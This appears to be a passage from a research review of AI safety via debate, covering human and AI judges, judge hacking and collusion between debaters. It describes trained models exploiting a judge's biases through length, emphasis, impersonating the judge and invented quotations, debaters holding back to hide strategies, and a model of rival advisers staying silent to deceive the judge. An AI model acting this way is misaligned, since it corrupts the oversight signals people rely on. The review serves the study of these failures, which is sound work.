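|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most, but they are comparing final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, in which judges hear a lone adviser. By that measure, debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the latter was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptics, if anything, more accurate. This difference between the groups is uncertain, because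 a test of whether prior beliefs changed debate's advantage was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose subjects on which they expected people's beliefs to be weaker. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Any advantage the debaters had over the judges came from what they knew and how well they argued, because they had no text that the judges couldn't see. The full project had 507 human participants, spread across debate, consultancy and several arrangements with more than one judge.

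Each participant first chose between two general beliefs, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific claims. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that supersonic flight was not viable. After reading the debate, they chose between the specific claims again.

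| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Consultancy, right general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, wrong general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The overall gain under debate was significant after the team corrected for the number of tests it ran (p = 0.028), but neither group's gain was significant by itself. Consultancy produced no gain but raised average confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 under debate.

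### How much the 2026 result shows

Carro and colleagues aimed for about half their judges to hold the wrong general belief, and removed responses at random where one side was over-represented. They also wrote each false claim to fit the wrong general belief. The starting figure of 41.3% therefore does not measure what the public knows. Random guessing would be right half the time, so more than half of the 16-point gain only brought judges up to that level.

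The final figure is also imprecise. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, so the results from this group alone don't rule out guessing after the debate. Two other groups in the project also read debates and answered individually before any discussion. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with an interval of roughly 53% to 64% around the final figure. The larger sample makes it much more likely that the benefit is real, but suggests that it is smaller than 16 points.

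The evidence that debate did better than consultancy is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Carro and colleagues tested whether accuracy changed under each method, and found a significant change under debate but not under consultancy. They don't report a test comparing the two methods directly for human judges. After the sessions, 53 of 92 debate judges and 39 of 80 consultancy judges were right, and a simple comparison of those proportions gives a p-value of about 0.25. Comparing the changes in accuracy favors debate more, with a difference of 19 percentage points and a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests. But the debate group started ten points lower, partly because fewer of its members held the right general belief, so it had more room to improve.

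Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit appeared to transfer to related questions. A further 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about American aviation policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These people scored 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance. The argument for transfer is that their final score was almost the same as that of people who answered the question debated. But the interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is compatible with no transfer at all.

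Accuracy of 57.6% gives a verdict a likelihood ratio of 0.576/0.424, or about 1.4. A listener who thought a claim 20% likely should raise that to about 25% after a verdict in its favour. The pooled accuracy of 58.6% also gives a ratio of about 1.4, with an interval from about 1.1 to 1.8.

Even this modest figure depends on the deliberate balance of beliefs among the judges. Verdicts had a ratio of about 2.4 when the judge's general belief was right and 0.8 when it was wrong, so in the second case a verdict for a claim was, if anything, slight evidence against it. Overall accuracy would be about 47% if nine judges in ten shared the misconception, and about 68% if nine in ten had the right belief. Someone who wants to use a verdict on a new question would need to know whether the judges' general belief was right, which is usually part of what they are trying to find out.

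### What it is worth to be talked round

A verdict combines what the judge believed beforehand with what the debate added. The published figures make it possible to separate the two by looking at people who changed their answer. If arguments carry evidence, people should switch more often when their first answer was wrong than when it was right. Dividing one rate by the other gives the likelihood ratio of being talked round:

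| Condition | Switched when first answer was wrong | Switched when first answer was right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 1.5 |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 3.0 |
| Science and technology claims, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 0.9 |
| Science and technology claims, debate (all three groups) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 2.2 |

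These numbers bear more directly than any average accuracy on the question raised by a persuasive adviser. Rahman and colleagues also tested a lone consultant who opposed the judge's first answer. The consultant won the judge over 75% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong, again a ratio of about 1.5. In the 2026 experiment, a judge's switch after a consultancy was no evidence that the consultant was right.

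Debate led far fewer people to abandon correct answers than consultancy did, but it did not correct more mistakes in either experiment. This is what one would expect if an opponent helps mainly by exposing bad arguments before they mislead people, and it is probably the best evidence from human judges for the hopeful view of debate.

The ratios are still low. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true, then reads a debate and is persuaded that it is true. If they judge as these participants did, they should raise their probability to between 35% and 43%. Being persuaded is evidence again, but they should still think the claim is more likely false than true.

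The ratios are also averages over people who began with different degrees of confidence. The researchers assigned the consultants' sides, so the consultancy figures leave out any evidence that an adviser's own choice of side might provide.

### More judges

Several independent verdicts can be stronger evidence than one judge's verdict, which may be weak. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028), and 65.3% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

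No group actually voted. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from answers that people had already given, so the result is a second analysis of the same debates and not an independent confirmation. The improvement is also about what simple probability would predict. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right

0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 ≈ 63%

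of the time. The same arithmetic works in reverse when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. Half the groups had a majority with the right general belief, and their weighted votes were correct 86% of the time after the debate. In the other half the figure was 44%. Adding judges with the same misconception would not have fixed this.

Discussion did not make people more accurate either. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A lone consultant also raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

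### Why AI judges did not show the same benefit

Using AI models as judges would make debate much cheaper, and most plans for training AI systems through debate rely on them to some extent. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. With no instruction about what to believe, the models scored as follows:

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
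| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were significant. The order of the arguments also strongly affected the three small models at the bottom of the table. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

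The stronger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so a debate could add little. To give the judges something to learn, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the wrong one. With the wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons. A model that kept its assigned belief may have been following the first instruction.

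Panels of AI judges were no more reliable as they grew from three to seven members. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, because members in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. In seven-member panels of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The members of those panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment cannot show which kind of variety helped.

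Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 78.5% on the COVID-19 debates when they gave it a persona modelled on a human participant, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Khan and colleagues found the opposite order for hidden stories, with 76% for AI judges and 88% for people. Part of the difference may be that the AI judges could have known something about COVID-19 beforehand but had much less chance to rely on memory for the hidden stories. An AI judge's accuracy on public facts can therefore be a poor measure of its ability to judge arguments.

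Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small models may be too weak to follow the debate. They call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the ability gap directly. It also fits poorly with their results for human judges, who benefited from debate even though Carro and colleagues presume they were further from the debaters' level than most of the AI judges were.

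### Debaters far beyond the judge

No experiment has tested people judging debaters far more capable than themselves on questions that nobody can answer. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment so far, including theirs, fully reproduces the situation debate is meant for. The usual substitute is "sandwiching", in which a non-expert works with a capable AI system and researchers compare the result with an expert's answer. This limits the method to questions that an expert can already answer.

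The gap in ability between the AI and its judges has also been limited. Claude Opus 4.5 knew more than its judges about quantum computers, but the questions concerned facts that an ordinary reader could understand once told, and none required a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, and they name the simplicity of the task as a main limitation.

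The dishonest debaters in these experiments may not have been very good at lying. Khan and colleagues note that their debaters had training that encourages honesty, and that debate might work differently with deceptive models. Carro and colleagues had to forbid their debaters from abandoning the general belief they were assigned, because otherwise both sides might have ended up arguing for the same position in different words. Michael and colleagues, who used human debaters, could not rule out strong dishonest strategies that nobody in their experiment discovered.

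The best available evidence about stronger debaters comes from comparing accuracy at different skill levels. In the 2023 experiment, when skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies, though either change could have been due to chance. Khan and colleagues had 20 versions of AI debaters compete before an AI judge, and found that the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew as the debaters became more persuasive. If that trend continued, verdicts would become better evidence as debaters improved. But all those debates were about short stories with checkable quotations, so a stronger honest debater could always find the passage that their opponent had left out.

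## Rhetoric, judge bias and debaters trained to win

The debaters in the human experiments wanted to win, but nobody had trained them on their judges' verdicts. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on such training, which reinforces whatever wins. If judges also respond to things other than truth, the training will reinforce those too. The result is called judge hacking, or winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

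### Why one bias is enough

Random mistakes by a judge slow training down but don't push it in a wrong direction. If a judge misreads one transcript in ten at random, no style of argument gains from the misreadings, and true answers still win more often. A systematic mistake can push training in a wrong direction because a debater can trigger it every time.

Suppose a judge is slightly too impressed by a certain tone, so that a debater who uses it wins 58.6% of evenly matched debates instead of 50%. At first, only 1% of the debater's speeches have this tone. If each round of training multiplies the odds of a style in proportion to how often it wins, the odds of this tone grow by a factor of 58.6/50, or about 1.17, per round. After 58 rounds, 99% of the speeches have it. Real training is messier, and the advantage may shrink once the opponent adopts the same tone. But this shift can happen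 without anyone intending it, and without the debater having any idea of deceiving the judge.

A trick that works on the judge may also be easier to learn than the subject under debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on a judge's verdicts with one trained on the correct answers to mathematics problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same whatever the question, while mathematical skills are specific to certain kinds of problem.

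Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how large this effect gets when there is no opponent. Wang trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a judge model, which could not see the right answer, accepted their final answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers, then tracked how many wrong answers passed. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two models. The last likelihood ratio is an upper limit because it assumes that the judge ended up accepting every right answer.

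| Size of judge (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Likelihood ratio of acceptance before training | Highest possible ratio late in training | Model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45%, 99% | 1.8 | 1.01 | 33%, 9% |
| 3 billion | 27%, 86% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 33%, 25% |
| 7 billion | 16%, 47% | 5.0 | 2.1 | 33%, 33% |

Within 150 training steps, the weakest judge's approval was no longer evidence that an answer was correct, as we would expect from the thought experiment about a persuasive adviser. Most of the approved wrong answers were fluent solutions. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Better judges were fooled less, but Wang tested only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to establish whether the judge's quality mattered more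 than the gap in ability between judge and model.

### Rhetoric in front of human judges

An opponent might prevent this by pointing out the trick. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric still sways people who hear both sides. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, each in three speeches. The judges had not read the story, and the debaters could interpret its facts but not invent any.

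The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement: giving too much weight to early information, overlooking faulty logic, trusting technical language and preferring longer answers. The rewritten side was sometimes the one accusing the culprit and sometimes the other, which separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

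The rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when its own speeches were manipulated and 50% of the time when its opponent's were, and the shift is about half that difference. The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length, but none was significant on its own. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have responded partly to content.

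Liu and colleagues screened the debates before any person saw them. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of unscreened rhetoric. But training also selects for what moves the judge, through a much more extensive search, so a trained debater might sway judges more.

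Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about debate from this result. First, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged. This removed the protection that debate is supposed to offer, because the opponent was answering the original arguments and could not point out the rhetoric. Second, the true side had almost no advantage for rhetoric to remove. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was around 52%, and a verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Liu and colleagues had deliberately made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of the story found most suspicious.

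They attribute the gap between 63% and 41% to speaking order. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could have arisen because two stories were easier.

The same shift would matter more where debate works well. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4. A liar who gains 8.6 points reduces the judge's accuracy to 71.4% and the ratio to 2.5. An honest debater who uses the same rhetoric raises them to 88.6% and 7.8. If both use it, the effects may roughly cancel, so a bias does the most damage when one side can exploit it better. Honest debaters might be at a disadvantage if honesty rules out some of the tricks.

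Noticing the rhetoric seemed to help. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants gave their verdict before they were asked about bias, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Among those who explained their reasoning, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence, but have not tested this.

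### Training debaters on a judge's verdicts

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which style to use, so their experiment can't show whether debaters would learn such styles through training. The first evidence on training, from the 2024 study *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, was encouraging. The debaters argued about stories hidden from an AI judge and learned from the judge's verdicts. Julian Michael, one of the researchers, reports in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the judge became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, and that debate was the only method tested with a significant improvement of this kind. But these debates again used hidden stories and assigned sides, which favour a stronger honest debater.

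Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment is closer to how developers would use debate. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles. As "Alice" it answered a competition-style mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it criticised Alice's solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. Bob's reward was one minus Alice's. In the debate training, the researchers used the right answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one model with the same judge but no Bob, and another directly on the right answers.

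| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Right answers used for training | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the right answers, but this gain is only two percentage points. It comes from three training runs without Bob and four with him, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the gain.

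The results after the peak matter more, because developers who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop training. Without Bob, the judge approved more and more solutions while Alice's accuracy fell. She began writing comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, Alice did not develop these habits, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

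However, Bob did not become honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, and instead looked for steps that Alice had skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems. He behaved the same way when told only to attack Alice, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

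The same thing happened, more usefully, when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, presumably because that was the easier way to win. This is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a dishonest tendency acquired in training.

### When the critic exploits the judge

These results depended on limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

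A 150-word limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake. It also addresses only a bias the researchers already knew about. Under the limit, Bob turned to bold text and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate the game, although Alice stayed accurate. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, Bob bluffed by inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply kept this weakened judge reliable for longer but made no difference with the stronger judge.

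Judge hacking also grew in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. That experiment also had a model solve mathematics problems while a critic attacked its solutions before a weaker judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising.

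Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the starting point. Wells and colleagues limited how much their model could reason before answering because it had nearly mastered its easier set of problems. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, on which both the solver and the critic still had plenty to learn. A critic with few real mistakes left to find may be able to win more often only through persuasion. But the word limits probably matter too, given what happened in Kenton and colleagues' own runs without them. The two experiments agree more on the effect of word limits than their conclusions suggest.

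The rising accuracy and worsening verdicts show that training can make the solver's answers better evidence while making the judge's verdicts worse evidence. A judge who rejects most solutions can still reject wrong ones slightly more often than right ones, and this difference is enough to teach the solver to be right. Training therefore helps someone who consults the adviser without running a debate, but harms someone who relies on the verdict of a new debate.

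### What an opponent contributes

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky and colleagues measured how well debate works as a reward signal, without training any models. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed. They tested five pairings of debaters with a weaker judge. In three, the judge gave better verdicts with a critic than when the proposer argued alone, and the other two showed no effect.

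In the three successful pairings, the critic had better judgement than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism like a witness's testimony. This matters for judge hacking, because a judge who stops checking can judge the criticism only by the critic's manner. With five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether these two features or the models' general ability explain the difference in results.

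Where critics helped, they mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. They reduced that error by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often judges rejected right answers. For a judge who approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a 9-point reduction in wrong approvals would raise the likelihood ratio of approval from 2 to about 2.6. A single criticism produced nearly all of this benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

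Another 2026 study, by Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated training by choosing among many attempts. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, and the researchers worked out which a debater would pick if it could keep whichever of several attempts the judge rated best. On programming problems, choosing solutions this way lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and letting the solver reply helped further. On formal mathematical proofs, though, replies lowered accuracy, and more time to think helped more than debate did.

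Choosing the most effective criticism instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference, so the benefit may come from hearing any competent criticism and not from an opponent trying hard to win. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary results suggest otherwise. When they trained Alice against a critic that did not learn, she did no better than with no critic, and they concluded that Bob has to improve alongside her.

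The difference may come from how hard each experiment pushed the solver. A solver can learn a fixed critic's blind spots over a long training run, but choosing the best of 10 or 20 attempts puts less pressure on it. Arcadia Alignment's researchers say that stronger critics might matter only once a solver has begun to exploit a fixed one. Their main analysis also covered only 28 problems. They turned off the models' private reasoning to save money, so critics tended to list several supposed flaws and withdraw them before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

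Showing a judge two answers does not seem to be enough alone to protect it from judge hacking. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose the better of two solutions, with no criticism of either, judge hacking set in faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, and the model learned those preferences more efficiently from comparisons.

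### Juries and correlated mistakes

Using several judges is another possible remedy. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and suggest that diverse juries may reduce the problem. A trick that works on one judge might fail on another, so a debater would need one that fools most of them. Carro and colleagues' own results for groups of three people fit this idea, but no debater had learned to exploit those judges.

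The jurors have to make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that mark answers right or wrong, gives a formula for how far a panel reduces the random variation in its members' errors. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, a panel of K judges is worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.75, and no number of them is worth more than 2. The best judges in the study shared most of their mistakes. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge.

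Kenton and colleagues' judge voted eight times on every solution, but all eight votes shared one model's biases, and Alice still learned to exploit the judge when she had no opponent. Even a varied panel may prove less independent than it first looks, because training rewards arguments that fool most of its members at once. None of these studies trained debaters against a varied panel, so it remains a reasonable guess that one would help.

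### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

The classic proofs about debate show that honest debaters can win, but not that training will teach them how. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this learning as a separate problem. In its model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions. A proposer suggests an answer to each, a responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know the ways the judge might decide, but not which one is correct. They never see the right answers and must infer them from the verdicts.

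Occasional wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes in this model. For any number d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes in total if the judge never errs, but every learner makes at least some constant multiple of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause about k extra mistakes in the long run, so the learner's error rate approaches the rate of bad labels. In debate, the error rate may stay above the rate of wrong verdicts, so a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong several times as often.

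This result covers the worst case, in which the judge's errors fall wherever they do the most harm. It shows that such problems exist but doesn't show that they are common. However, judge hacking makes errors fall in harmful places, so the worst case is more relevant here than it would be if the errors were random.

Lechner and colleagues also found problems that opposing debaters can never learn but that cooperating ones can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose their arguments to find out how the judge decides, while opposing debaters choose theirs to win. This doesn't make cooperation safe, because Lechner and colleagues assume that the cooperating pair wants to find the truth. Researchers make debaters compete because nobody can be sure of that.

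### What has to hold before people rely on trained debaters

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In this one, written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, an AI system does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. Debate training is meant to make it honest. The argument needs all of the following:

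1. Human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that decide debates.
2. The rules prevent dishonest debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this, and so on most important questions having stable arguments.
3. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play, and at that point they give wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
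4. The debaters have not held back during training.
5. The system does not become much less honest once people start using it.
6. The setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

The experiments on rhetoric and judge hacking bear mainly on the first condition. If debaters can exploit a judge's bias, training them towards their best possible play makes the bias more harmful, so meeting the third condition can worsen a failure of the first. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent and a word limit can keep a judge reliable through one training run on mathematics. They don't show this for questions without a checkable answer, where the researchers expect sound reasoning to be harder to distinguish from plausible or flattering arguments.

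There is also some evidence on the third condition. Kenton and colleagues set versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the reverse. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving, and they saw no sign of the two cycling through the same strategies. This suggests that play had settled down, though it can't rule out a much better strategy that neither side had tried.

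The fourth condition concerns deliberate restraint, which researchers call exploration hacking. A debater might never use a certain counterargument because it does not want people to learn of it, and training can't reinforce what a debater never tries. Buhl and colleagues, who wrote the sketch, say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward barely falls, Bob has found no important weakness that she had been hiding. But this assumes that Bob tries his best, and he may be a copy of the same model and hold back too.

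To meet the fifth condition, the developers would keep running debates on the system's answers and retraining the system after release. That works only if the system can't do serious harm before the next round of training. If one bad decision could lose at most 0.01% of what is at stake, and retraining happens every 100 decisions, at most 1% could be lost between rounds. In the sketch, the research system therefore runs in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after each run of about 12 hours. The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgements, partly because people are likely to have more systematic biases about them.

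Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. Even a complete argument would limit only how often the system is wrong on average. That may be acceptable for a long series of small research tasks, but much less so for someone asking an adviser about a single irreversible decision.

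## Whether rival advisers really oppose each other

A debater's failure to refute an argument is evidence for that argument only if the debater would have refuted a bad one. The debater needs a reason to attack and the ability to find the flaw. Two AI advisers can lack a reason to attack if both aim to hide something from the judge, and they can miss flaws if they make the same mistakes. When one adviser writes the case for every side, there may be no real opponent.

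Even a modest chance that an opponent won't really oppose makes an argument's survival much weaker evidence. Suppose an opponent would expose an error 90% of the time, so that an argument's survival has a likelihood ratio of 10. If there is a 20% chance that this opponent will keep quiet whatever it finds, the chance of exposure falls to 72% and the ratio to 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Survival then raises a 20% prior to 47% instead of 71%.

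### When both advisers prefer silence

Collusion means that debaters act on a shared interest against the judge, with or without communicating. A zero-sum reward discourages it because no bargain can benefit both sides. Irving and colleagues add that this holds over a series of debates, because a debater that remembers earlier rounds still gains nothing by going easy on its rival in the hope of a favour later. They also warn against rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. Nobody has an independent test of honesty to base that reward on, so the two could earn it with false statements that agree with each other.

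A debater may care about something besides its score. The economic theorems on opposed interests concern what the parties want, while a scoring rule only makes their points zero-sum. Suppose two advisers have learned the same trick for swaying judges. Either could win a debate by pointing out that the other is using it, but the developers would then train the trick out of both, so both may stay silent if they care more about keeping the trick than about winning.

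A small model, invented here for illustration, shows when they would keep quiet. A win is worth V to each adviser, and each has an even chance of winning if neither mentions the trick. An adviser that exposes it alone is certain to win. If both expose it, their chances are even again. Once it is out, each adviser loses C, whoever exposed it. One adviser's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival stays silent | Rival exposes the trick |
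|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | V/2 | −C |
| Expose the trick | V − C | V/2 − C |

If the rival is silent, speaking is worth V − C and silence is worth V/2. Silence is therefore better when

C > V/2

If each adviser would lose more than half the value of a win by being exposed, both will stay silent as long as each expects the other to. The verdict is then a coin toss, with a likelihood ratio of 1, even though either adviser could have told the judge what was wrong.

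If C is above zero but less than half of V, each adviser does better by speaking, whatever its rival does. Both would do better if neither spoke, but the contest makes them reveal the information, as the designers of debate intend.

Advisers can also break their silence at higher costs, because one that stays quiet while its rival speaks loses the debate and still bears the cost. An adviser should speak if it thinks the chance that its rival will speak is greater than 1 − V/(2C). This threshold is one in six when the cost is 60% of the value of a win, and 90% when the cost is five times that value.

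Two features of ordinary debate, evenly matched sides and repetition, make silence easier to maintain in this model. An adviser with only a 10% chance of winning has so much to gain from speaking that it stays quiet only if the cost exceeds 90% of a win. To see the effect of repetition, suppose that each debate offers something new to expose, that there is always a 90% chance of another debate between the same advisers, and that if either breaks the silence, the other will speak in every later debate. Silence is then the better choice whenever the cost is more than 5% of a win. Irving and colleagues' point about repeated debates doesn't help here, because the game is no longer zero-sum.

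Rival advisers might stop opposing each other if a very capable debater tampered with the software that runs the debate so that both sides won forever. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but would have to prefer that single win to winning forever.

Training works against silence, because the reward depends on winning and not on C. If a debater occasionally speaks up, it wins, and training reinforces speaking up. Silence lasts only if neither debater ever tries this. Such avoidance is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule it out. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the critic attacked the solver even though both were the same model, but they had no obvious secret to protect.

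### Whether different systems could collude

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can readily prevent collusion among AI systems, even highly capable ones that nobody trusts. He was answering a common assumption that such systems would inevitably side with one another against people. In a later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he again lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of this table applies them to a debate between two copies of one model:

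| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Two copies in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Easier |
| A plan that works even if some refuse to join | A plan that fails unless everyone joins | Harder, because either debater can end it by speaking |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Mixed: the histories are identical but the rewards are opposed |
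| Free communication | Limited channels | Mixed: each reads everything the other writes, but so does the judge |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that reveal little | Depends on whether the debaters remember earlier debates |
| Common knowledge of all these circumstances | No such knowledge | Easier |

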